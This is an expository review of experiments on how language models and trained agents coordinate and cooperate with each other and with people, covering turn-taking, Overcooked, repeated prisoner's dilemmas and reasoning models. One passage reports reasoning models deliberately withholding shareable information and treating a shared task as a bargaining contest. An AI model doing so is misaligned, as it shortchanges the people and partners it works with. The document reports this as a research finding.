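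Giving way first can make coordination worse. Akata and colleagues programmed a partner that opened with the other player's favourite option and then alternated between the two. When two of these programs played each other, both gave way in the first round and then switched every round, so they never made the same choice.

People often end up taking turns in this game, according to earlier research that Akata and colleagues cite. But they don't always, as the silent pairs in the Block Dilemma showed.

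### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata and colleagues first had five language models from 2023 and earlier play 1,224 short games with each other. They divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had played entirely for its benefit. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma and 0.80 in games like the battle of the sexes. The 0.80 is better than it looks, because even two perfect turn-takers would score only 0.85 with payoffs of 10 and 7.

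The test with the alternating program is better evidence. GPT-4 played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes with it and chose its own preferred option every time, so their choices matched in only five rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35, when taking turns would have given them 85 each. GPT-4 therefore did worse by not adapting, whereas its failure to forgive a single defection in the prisoner's dilemma could pass for good play, because defecting earned it more.

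GPT-4 still failed to alternate when the researchers varied the wording and cover story, as they had done in the prisoner's dilemma. When they gradually changed the payoffs to make the other option better for GPT-4, it kept choosing that one instead.

GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating moves but did not use these predictions when choosing its own. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move as well as choose its own, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same game as one between two other players, it predicted the alternation from round 3.

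Akata and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move first and then choose its own in the light of the prediction. With this method, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5. These are the results over ten rounds, with the points worked out from the moves:

| | Rounds in which the players met | GPT-4's points | Program's points |
|---|---|---|---|
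| **GPT-4 choosing directly** | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| **GPT-4 predicting first** | 8 | 71 | 65 |
| **Perfect turn-taking** | 10 | 85 | 85 |

The improvement may have come from considering the partner or simply from having room to reason, since the standard version made GPT-4 answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first. When two copies of GPT-4 both predicted the other's move before choosing, they chose the same option in every round, but it was always player 1's favourite, so they never took turns. Predicting first therefore helped GPT-4 follow a pattern its partner had already set, which is useful with people who take turns but doesn't by itself make the outcome fair.

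### The same method with 195 people

Akata and colleagues then tested the method with 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told them that each partner could be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played with GPT-4. For some participants, GPT-4 chose its move directly, and for the others, it predicted the participant's move first.

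In the battle of the sexes, people made the same choice as GPT-4 more often when it predicted first, and they earned more points. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly (p = 0.01), but people's scores did not measurably change (p = 0.64). In that game, a person earns three points more from joint cooperation than from joint defection, but two points less than from defecting on a cooperative partner. The points people gained from less joint defection may have been offset by the points they lost by defecting less often on a cooperative partner.

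People were also more likely to think their partner was human when GPT-4 predicted first. Because they didn't know whether they were playing with a person or a machine, the trial can't show whether they would take turns as readily with a partner they knew was a machine. Predicting first made GPT-4 a better partner, but the trial included no pairs of people, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 became as good a partner as a person.

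### Newer models

The evidence on models later than GPT-4 (2023) is mixed. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had models from 2024 play a repeated battle of the sexes. By the end of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. But coordination doesn't show that the players took turns, because they can also coordinate perfectly if one of them always gives way.

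Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired each of four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with a copy of itself for 50 rounds. When the models answered directly, three of the four pairs settled on player A's favourite option in practically every round, although player B's instructions showed that it would earn more from the other one. The researchers caution that the order of the options may have influenced the choice.

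Reasoning step by step before each move did not lead these models to take turns. Player B began to push for its preferred option, and three of the four pairs moved away from the equilibrium they had reached when answering directly. Only the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, which had coordinated worst when answering directly, came closer to an equilibrium. So the benefit GPT-4 got from predicting its partner's move doesn't extend to every kind of reasoning. Thinking harder about its own interests may give a player more reasons to insist on the option it prefers.

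Some models switch moves every round without coordinating with their partner, so a high switching rate alone doesn't show that they have a turn-taking convention. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), agents based on the Qwen and Granite models played ten rounds of four games. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their move after every round. They did this even in the game Harmony, where one move is always best and there is no reason to take turns. In Snowdrift, another name for Chicken, taking turns means that one player gives way while the other doesn't. Yet in 514 of the 583 Qwen pairs where both players alternated perfectly, the two made the same move each round, which would have them both giving way in one round and clashing in the next.

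The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including much more recent ones, up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used the same payoffs of 10 and 7 as Akata and colleagues, and one of the fixed partners alternated. Players matched in between 62% and 85% of rounds, depending on the model, and the study concludes that models have become alike in coordination. However, this rate combines six games, so it can't show which models would take turns with the alternating partner. One of the games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so a high rate there isn't a sign of success. The newest models also played each fixed partner only once per game.

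*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a bargaining task in which two players divide items without talking and lose points if they both claim the same ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B avoided most of these conflicts and earned high payoffs for both sides, doing much better than the smaller GPT-oss-20B. Giving the models more reasoning did not help, which fits what Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found.

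None of these studies had people play the battle of the sexes with a current model, so it is unclear how well today's models would take turns with a person. A simple, direct test would have people play 20 or more rounds with a current model, knowing it was an AI, and measure how often the pair coordinated, how equally they shared the points and who gave way first. Some pairs could exchange messages, which would probably make the task much easier, as it did for S# and people in games including the alternator game.

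Tests with two copies of one model may overstate how well it would coordinate with a person, who doesn't share its tendencies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes two copies that separately choose option A in a single round and earn 3 and 2 points, compared with 1.2 each if both randomised as the game's mixed equilibrium requires. Two copies have the same training and similar tendencies, which helps when they need to make the same choice but can hurt when they need to take different roles.

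### Private habits

Coordinating without an agreement is a serious problem for agents that learn by self-play, which practise with copies of themselves. Self-play works extremely well in competitive games such as Go, but in a cooperative task it can produce a team that works together perfectly and can't work with anyone else.

Researchers often study coordination using tasks in which both players receive the same score. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so neither has a reason to exploit the other or retaliate. If a person and a machine do badly together, the cause must be a lack of skill or a failure to adapt to each other. The most popular task is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. They earn points for each delivery and have to divide the work without getting in each other's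 way.

Suppose the kitchen is a narrow ring that cooks can walk around in either direction. Two cooks do well if they go in the same direction, but keep blocking each other if they go in opposite directions. An agent that practises with itself will settle on one direction by chance and do well from then on, but nothing in its training shows it that the other direction would have worked too.

Self-play trains an agent to get the highest average score it can when teamed with a copy of itself. The agent's score with a person plays no part in the training, so more practice can make it better with its copy without making it any better with people.

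Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found different habits in agents that had learned separately, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some agents holding an onion in the bottom left corner preferred to go clockwise, and others anticlockwise. In another kitchen, agents standing next to a pot with an onion differed on whether to use that pot or move on. Each choice worked for agents that had learned to expect it.

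### Overcooked and Hanabi with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced the Overcooked task in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Their self-play agents did very well with each other but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with an imitator as their partner did better with people than the self-play agents did, though by a smaller margin than with the imitator. The improvement seemed to come from the agents adapting to what the person was doing.

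Blonski and colleagues trained an optimiser in a similar way for the prisoner's dilemma, and people treated it differently from how they treated a human partner. People have less reason to do this in Overcooked because they share the agent's score.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to play with people without any records of human play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, they trained self-play agents separately, so that they developed different habits, and saved versions from early, middle and late in their training. A new agent then practised with all of them. Practising with the clumsy early versions prepared it for partners who make mistakes. It scored higher with people than either a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human imitator, and people preferred playing with it.

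A high score doesn't guarantee that people will like a partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give only a few hints, so they have to work out why a partner gave each one. Participants played with a program that followed human-written rules and with a learned agent. The learned agent was trained not to rely on arbitrary details, such as which colour is which, and this was meant to keep it from developing private habits.

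Teams scored about equally well with both programs, but people clearly preferred the one with written rules and mostly viewed the learned one negatively. A hint is only useful if the other player can interpret it, and people may have found the written rules easier to follow.

### Practising with many partners in many kitchens

Most Overcooked agents train in the same kitchen where researchers later test them. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues instead trained self-play agents in many different kitchens, so the agents couldn't rely on a memorised route. According to Zhang and colleagues, this change on its own led to effective cooperation with people.

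However, varied surroundings don't remove every private habit. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simpler task, in which two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two places and stay there. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves in many layouts coped well with new layouts but did worse with new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had practised with many partners as well as in many layouts.

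Zhang and colleagues used the same combination in Overcooked. They trained six partners by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, keeping early, middle and late versions of each. The final agent then practised with all the versions. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after each step, which required anticipating its partner's movements.

This resembles the method that helped GPT-4, since both agents predict what their partner will do. GPT-4 needed only a new instruction, while the Overcooked agent had three billion steps of training. When Zhang and colleagues left out the prediction, the agent did clearly worse with unfamiliar agents.

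Seventy-three people then played short games with the new agent and five others, in random order, in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all five, even though it had never trained in these kitchens and four of the others had. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

The agent seems to have adjusted to its partner's skill. With an experienced artificial partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to complete the other one. With a less experienced partner, it was more likely to walk to the other pot and add the last onion itself, so that at least one soup started cooking. When it played with people, its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched the Overcooked experience they reported. It also predicted their movements better than chance, and more accurately in games with higher scores. Good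 predictions may help the team, or skilled players may just be easier to predict.

Beating other agents is a lower standard than matching a human partner, and the comparison included no human pairs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents. It tested 40 people in 60-second games and attributes the gap to differences in the players' experience with Overcooked. That is plausible, since a beginner would score poorly with any partner. But an agent that adapts badly to beginners would produce the same gap. Comparing human pairs with mixed pairs of equal experience would help separate the two explanations.

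### What people learn about their partner

A person can also adapt to the machine. Experiments in which people meet each agent for only a minute or two can easily miss this. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people got better at Overcooked over successive games, while teams of a person and an AI stayed at about the same level. People in the mixed teams tended to deliver the soup and leave more of the onions to the AI. This apparent division of labour did not raise the score.

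The difference may arise because two people develop a strategy together, while a trained agent already has one. If the agent can't change, the person has to do all the adapting and can improve the result only as far as the agent's strategy allows. The scores may also have stayed level because the agent was already so skilled that there was little left to learn.

Research on people who receive advice from AI suggests that their learning matters more than most experiments allow for. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 74 studies of tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development re-examined the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025).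 They concluded that most of the studies had given people almost no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session with about 30 tasks and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies told any participants what the right answer had been.

Berger and colleagues compared results with and without this feedback. The figures below show, in standard deviations, how much better or worse people did with AI than the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better, with 95% ranges in brackets.

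| | All results | Results where the AI explained its advice |
|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| **Without feedback** | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations seem to help only when people can check whether the AI was right. Without feedback, a convincing explanation may lead people to follow bad advice. In studies where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

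The positive part of this finding is still uncertain. Only 24 of the 370 results came from settings with both feedback and explanations, and their range includes zero. No study randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release on the published version, presents the earlier verdict on such teams as too pessimistic but stresses that the causal question needs new experiments. The best-supported conclusion is that the older studies can't show how well people would work with AI after more practice.

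Taking advice also differs from playing a game together because an adviser's answer is right or wrong whatever the person does, while the best move in the battle of the sexes depends on what the partner does. Players in repeated games automatically get feedback from the result of each round, but they usually get no explanation of their partner's moves. When a person fails to coordinate with a partner that keeps repeating its move, they can see that the round went badly but not whether the partner is insisting, confused or waiting for its turn.

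A better experiment would have each person play many games with the same agent and vary whether the agent explained its moves. Half of the agents would keep learning, while the others would stay fixed. If the main limit is that people need time to learn how the agent plays, teams with a fixed agent should improve with practice, especially when it explains its moves. If scores rise only when the agent learns too, the fixed agent's habits are the obstacle.

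## Reading the situation: time horizon, partners, norms and intuition

Besides responding to their partner's last move, people cooperate more when the game is likely to continue and when they will meet the same partner again. Their habits also differ from country to country. A machine that misses these cues may keep cooperating when nothing deters its partner from defecting, or defect when cooperation would have lasted.

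Language models differ so much in how often they cooperate that it is hard to generalize about them. Among the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between generations, falling from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rising from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Results for an old or small model are therefore poor evidence about a current one.

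### How long the game will last

Akata and colleagues report, without giving figures, that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the continuation probability δ. They suggest that a model trained to predict the next word may focus on the immediate context and be unable to plan ahead. But later models also start with this kind of training, and some do change their play at the end, so this can't be the whole explanation.

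Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 a version of Dal Bó's experiment on random and fixed endings. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, and the models played each other. The table shows own cooperation, with the human figures from the original experiment:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
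|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 9% | 27% | 38% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| **All six models** | 33% | 38% | 38% | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 100% | 100% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 31% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 63% | 65% | 66% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31% | 48% | 37% | 22% | 38% | 47% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 3% | 23% | 14% | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| **o1** | 3% | 9% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
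| **DeepSeek R1** | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only when δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54, so raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 should matter a lot. People cooperated ten percentage points more at 0.75, but the models' average cooperation rate did not change. Even Q-learning algorithms, which cooperate less readily than people, generally cooperate more as δ rises.

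The models also cooperated twice as often when the instructions gave a zero chance of another round as they did in a one-round game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rose from 38% to 100%. The two games are the same, and people treated them alike. Zheng and colleagues think any mention of a future may prompt these models to cooperate, whatever the odds. Each session had only four copies of each model among its 24 players, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

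Other results from the same period show how much the response to a shorter time horizon depends on the model. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance of the game ending after each round was 10%, 25% or, in one test, 75%. Google's Gemini became harsher as that chance rose. After cooperating with a partner who defected, it cooperated again 3.4% of the time at 10% and 1.7% of the time at 25%. At 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10% and 25%, even though it had less to gain from forgiveness.

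### What newer models do in the last round

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from games with a known end. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against generous and extortionate programs. They also told the models whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and showed them a picture of its face after each round. Defecting on a cooperative partner earned 7 points instead of 5, and in the last round the partner could no longer retaliate.

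The comparison of 25 models used ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and set the newest models against a range of fixed strategies. Both sets of results appear here:

| Model | Partner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | Generous program | Always |
| **GPT-5.2** | Generous program | Never |
| **Gemini 3** | Generous program | Always if the partner had a good reputation |
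| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | Various fixed strategies | 59% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Various fixed strategies | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Various fixed strategies | 0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Various fixed strategies | 0% |

Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. Some of the fixed strategies defect often, so the model was most likely returning its partner's last move right up to the end, and the figures of 57% and 59% probably don't mean that the Claude models were undecided. This fits what de Melo and colleagues found, since the models mostly defected on extortionate programs in the last round.

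People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. So the Claude models cooperated much more at the end than people do, and the Gemini models in that study cooperated less. Gemini 3 Pro also stopped cooperating more abruptly. It cooperated in more than 54% of cases up to round nine and never in round ten, while cooperation between people starts to break down a few rounds before the end.

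The study interprets Claude's play as cooperation for its own sake but concedes that the models may simply not apply backward induction. Either way, a partner who knew they were playing Claude could exploit this by defecting in the last round and keeping the extra points. A person playing GPT-5.2 would instead risk being exploited by the model.

The table shows conflicting results for Gemini 3. It cooperated to the end with partners who had good reputations in one study, but two Gemini 3 models never did in the other. The first study described the choices as a green and a blue project, supplied a reputation and a face, and asked for an explanation of each move, while the second labelled the choices only with letters. Last-round play therefore seems to depend on the presentation as well as the model. In the larger study, the newest models also completed each combination of game and opponent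 only once, so its figures for individual models are imprecise.

Neither study varied δ or the length of the prisoner's dilemma. Current models can evidently take a known ending into account, and some do, but it is still unknown whether they cooperate more when the game is expected to last longer. Between people, that response matters most.

### Partners who stay and partners who change

A player who will never meet a partner again can neither reward nor punish them, so people have good reason to cooperate less with strangers. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested whether five small open models do the same. Its human figures come from an earlier 100-round experiment, in which people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed.

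Most of the models showed no such drop:

- Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions.
- Gemma 7B went from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners.
- Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both.
- Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed.
- Phi Mini MoE rose from 28% to 50% when partners changed.

Gao and Raffo ran no statistical tests in this small study, and each model seems to have played only one series of 100 rounds per version. The two versions also differed in more than whether the partner changed. With changing partners, the model received no history of its opponent's moves and faced an agent without memory, so it had less to react to. The results provide little evidence about larger models.

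A bigger experiment gives a less one-sided picture. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed copies of a model in networks of about 600 players, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. In one version the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other the researchers reshuffled them every round. They used the networks and payoffs of an earlier experiment with people, and tested Llama 4 most thoroughly. These are the average cooperation rates:

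| | People, fixed neighbours | People, changing neighbours | Llama 4, fixed neighbours | Llama 4, changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone has the same number of neighbours** | 37% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| **Some have many more neighbours than others** | 41% | 32% | 31% | 36% |

Llama 4 followed the human pattern in the first network and reversed it in the second. The simulated rates come from single runs, so the reversal could be due to chance.

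Newer models respond strongly to who their partner is. The three that de Melo and colleagues tested in 2026 cooperated with generous programs in 91% of rounds and with extortionate ones in 18%. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation (62%) than a bad one (42%). But every partner stayed for all 20 rounds, so the results don't show whether these models would treat a partner they met only briefly any differently.

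### Local norms

A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group should behave. People bring norms into a game, as the difference between Japanese and American players in the trust game suggests, and also pick them up from those around them. There is much less evidence on whether models do either.

One way to look for imported norms is to change the language of the instructions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a ten-round public goods game with versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% in both English and Vietnamese but often fell faster and further in Vietnamese. The models may just have understood the Vietnamese instructions less well. Showing that they had learned Vietnamese norms would require comparing them with people in Vietnam.

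Some evidence suggests that models adjust to the group they are in. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had groups of four, drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds of a public goods game. At first, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. In mixed groups, GPT-4o gradually contributed less and o1 more, and groups with two of each ended below 50%. People following a local norm would converge in the same way, but simple reciprocity would also produce this pattern.

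Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models enforce norms by spending tokens to reward or punish other members of their group. In the human experiment they copied, people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed about as much as people did, 18.7 tokens out of 20 compared with 18.3. A group of copies of one generous model can evidently cooperate without punishment. It is less clear whether rewards alone would deter a determined free rider.

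### Matching the average without matching the people

Some researchers hope to replace human participants with language models, which are cheap and don't get tired. A model used this way has to reproduce how people play, not merely cooperate.

The network study is a good test because it compares patterns of cooperation as well as the average. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open models on one network and chose Llama 4 because its overall cooperation came closest to the human data. Selecting the model this way makes its match with the human average less impressive, and Llama 4 still cooperated less than people did when neighbours stayed the same. It did reproduce the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off.

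Individual copies of Llama 4 behaved less like people. In the network where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the copies. The human group included committed cooperators and committed defectors, while most of the copies behaved much alike. In the network where the number of neighbours varied, the gap nearly vanished (16 points for people and 15 for the model), perhaps because the copies faced different situations. The copies also responded differently from people to their neighbours' previous moves. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random improved the match with people in some respects, but not in this one.

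Experiments by de Melo and colleagues suggest that newer models show the same lack of variety. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the partner's strategy affected cooperation relative to how much players in the same situation differed. The figure was 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 for people. Models and people reacted in the same direction, but people varied far more.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) sounds much more positive. It compares three small open models with more than 500 people who had played at a games festival in Barcelona. The games kept R at 10 and P at 5 and varied T and S, which gave 121 games, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. People cooperated 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, 57% for Qwen 2.5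 7B and 72% for Mistral 7B. Llama was closest to people both in its average rate and in which games it cooperated in.

But Llama's choices looked almost random when the researchers simply asked for them. The human pattern appeared only after they guided the model through a series of reasoning steps and used a second model to discard illogical answers. Every game lasted one round, so the study can't show whether Llama would forgive a defection or respond to the prospect of more rounds. The "predictions" in the title are for games that people had not yet played.

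Two of these studies tested the same Qwen model. In Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study, which used single games and long prompts, the model stayed close to the game-theoretic equilibrium, which means defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In Gao and Raffo's study, which used repeated games and one-letter answers, it cooperated in all 200 rounds. With a small model, then, the experimenter's prompt can affect its behavior more than anything it has learned about people.

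### Is cooperation a habit?

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people cooperate by habit and become more selfish when they reflect. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they get used to it and carry the habit into one-off games, where they would realize with a little thought that defecting earns more. In a public goods game, people who decided faster were indeed more likely to contribute.

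Speed alone is weak evidence that cooperation is intuitive, because people may also decide quickly when they find a choice easy. Researchers have therefore made some participants hurry and others wait. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis supported the hypothesis, but in the same year Capraro and Cococcioni found that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made people more selfish. A joint replication by 21 laboratories in 2017 found practically no overall difference in cooperation between hurried and unhurried people, although many participants had missed the time limit. The hypothesis may hold under some conditions, but it is too unsettled to serve as a benchmark for machines.

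### Models that reason before they answer

Still, the hypothesis suggested an experiment. Some language models answer at once, while "reasoning models" first write out intermediate steps. Li and Shirado compared the two kinds in four families, asking each model 100 times for its choice in a single prisoner's dilemma:

| Developer | Model that answers directly | Cooperated | Reasoning model | Cooperated |
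|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 16% |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% |
| **DeepSeek** | V3 | 3% | R1 | 0% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | The same with extended thinking | 96% |

In every model family, the reasoning version cooperated less, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as in reasoning, so the large gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The Claude comparison changed only whether reasoning was switched on, and cooperation barely fell.

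Another test held the model fixed and asked GPT-4o to reason in steps before a single public goods game. Its cooperation rate dropped from 96% without the steps to 33% with 15 of them. So reasoning can have a large effect on one model and a small one on another. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest", which already favours not cooperating.

Over several rounds, groups that cooperated less earned less. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

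Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar gap over 15 rounds with groups of seven. Models that answered directly (DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of GPT-4o) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. Within o3-mini, however, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at the medium and 12.6 at the high one. The high setting was run only once, and that group earned the least of all. It handed out nearly as many punishments as rewards, and each punishment destroyed four tokens.

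### Later results point the other way

The newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested were not less cooperative than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. They also understood the payoffs better. In a version of the game where cooperating is always the best move, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so about 60% of the time.

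A common weakness of such comparisons applies here, as the generations differ in more than reasoning. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every move, but didn't ask this of the older ones in the main runs. Even with their reasoning cut short, the newer models beat the older ones in the easy game, so part of the improvement probably came from training.

Two comparisons in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time with reasoning and 40% without it. The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time, and the standard version 28.5%. Neither difference suggests that reasoning makes a model selfish.

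The payoffs explain some of the disagreement. A model that works out the consequences of a single prisoner's dilemma has a reason to defect. The same kind of calculation favours cooperation when the partner is generous and many rounds remain. Better reasoning should lower cooperation in the single game and raise it in the repeated one, and it mostly did.

But some reasoning models also hold back when they would lose nothing by cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some agents deliberately withheld information that they could have shared without hurting themselves. OpenAI's o3 wrote about leverage and bargaining positions. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to write about trades although the task had no market, so they seem to have treated a shared job as a negotiation.

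An AI agent can recognise the type of game and still be a poor partner. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), leading models identified the game very accurately but differed widely as partners. Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models tested, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the worst for 14. Similarly, GPT-4 had earlier predicted its partner's turn-taking but didn't act on the prediction.

### Why the likeness to human intuition is only an analogy

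Li and Shirado borrowed their title from the 2012 paper and describe models' behaviour as parallel to people's. The parallel is between two patterns of results and doesn't show that the same process produced them.

A person who answers quickly may be following a habit formed over years of dealing with others. A model that answers directly has no such history, and Li and Shirado suggest that its cooperation comes from training in which people rewarded helpful and considerate answers. Developers could have rewarded something else. DeepSeek V3, which also answers directly, defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

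Reflection also differs between people and models. Time pressure stops a person from thinking a choice through, while developers train a reasoning model to produce more text, in a particular way, before it answers. That text may not reveal how the model reached its decision. De Melo and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can be a justification made up afterwards, and they treat the comparison with fast and slow human thinking only as a metaphor.

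The analogy is of limited use because it implies that more reasoning should reduce cooperation in general, and the results from Haiku 4.5 and o3-mini don't bear this out. It fits the data better to explain a model's cooperation by what it earns from cooperating in that situation and whether its training has taught it to give weight to those earnings.

### Imitating people and cooperating with them

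Most of the studies above compare models with people, but similarity to people is the wrong standard for judging a model meant to cooperate with them. People often defect first and break their promises, and a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same.

In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people who could chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated with it at least as much as people who chatted with each other, even though the model didn't play or talk like a person.

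Imitating human play doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Blonski and colleagues built an imitator from records of human play, and people cooperated with it less than they did with each other.

People need to know what their partner will do next, and a machine that states a simple rule and keeps to it is easier to predict than most humans. This matters more than whether the partner is humanlike, though people do sometimes find a humanlike partner easier to understand.

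Imitation matters when a model stands in for people. Suppose a city wants to know whether residents who look after a shared garden should keep the same neighbours or change plots every season, and it tests both plans on simulated residents. If these behave like Gemma 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B, changing plots will seem harmless, but in the experiment with real people, cooperation fell by half when partners changed. A simulation could also mislead the city if it got the average right but left out the few residents who never do their share, because those are the residents the rules have to deal with.

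Training a machine partner on simulated people combines the two purposes. The simulated people have to be lifelike, including in how they treat a machine, but the partner does not. The optimiser that Blonski and colleagues trained probably earned so little because its simulated people did not treat a machine the way real people do.

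## Machines in groups of people

In a two-player game, each player knows who defected, and retaliation hurts only that player. When four people share a common pot, someone who stops contributing because of one free rider also hurts the members who did contribute, so tit for tat and similar strategies are much less useful. But machines can also play a new role in groups, by changing how people treat each other without being anyone's partner.

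### A four-player example

Suppose four players in a public goods game each have 20 tokens. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, so each token in it pays 0.4 tokens to every member. If players contribute either everything or nothing, they earn:

| Number of contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 32 | – |
| **3** | 24 | 44 |
| **2** | 16 | 36 |
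| **1** | 8 | 28 |
| **0** | – | 20 |

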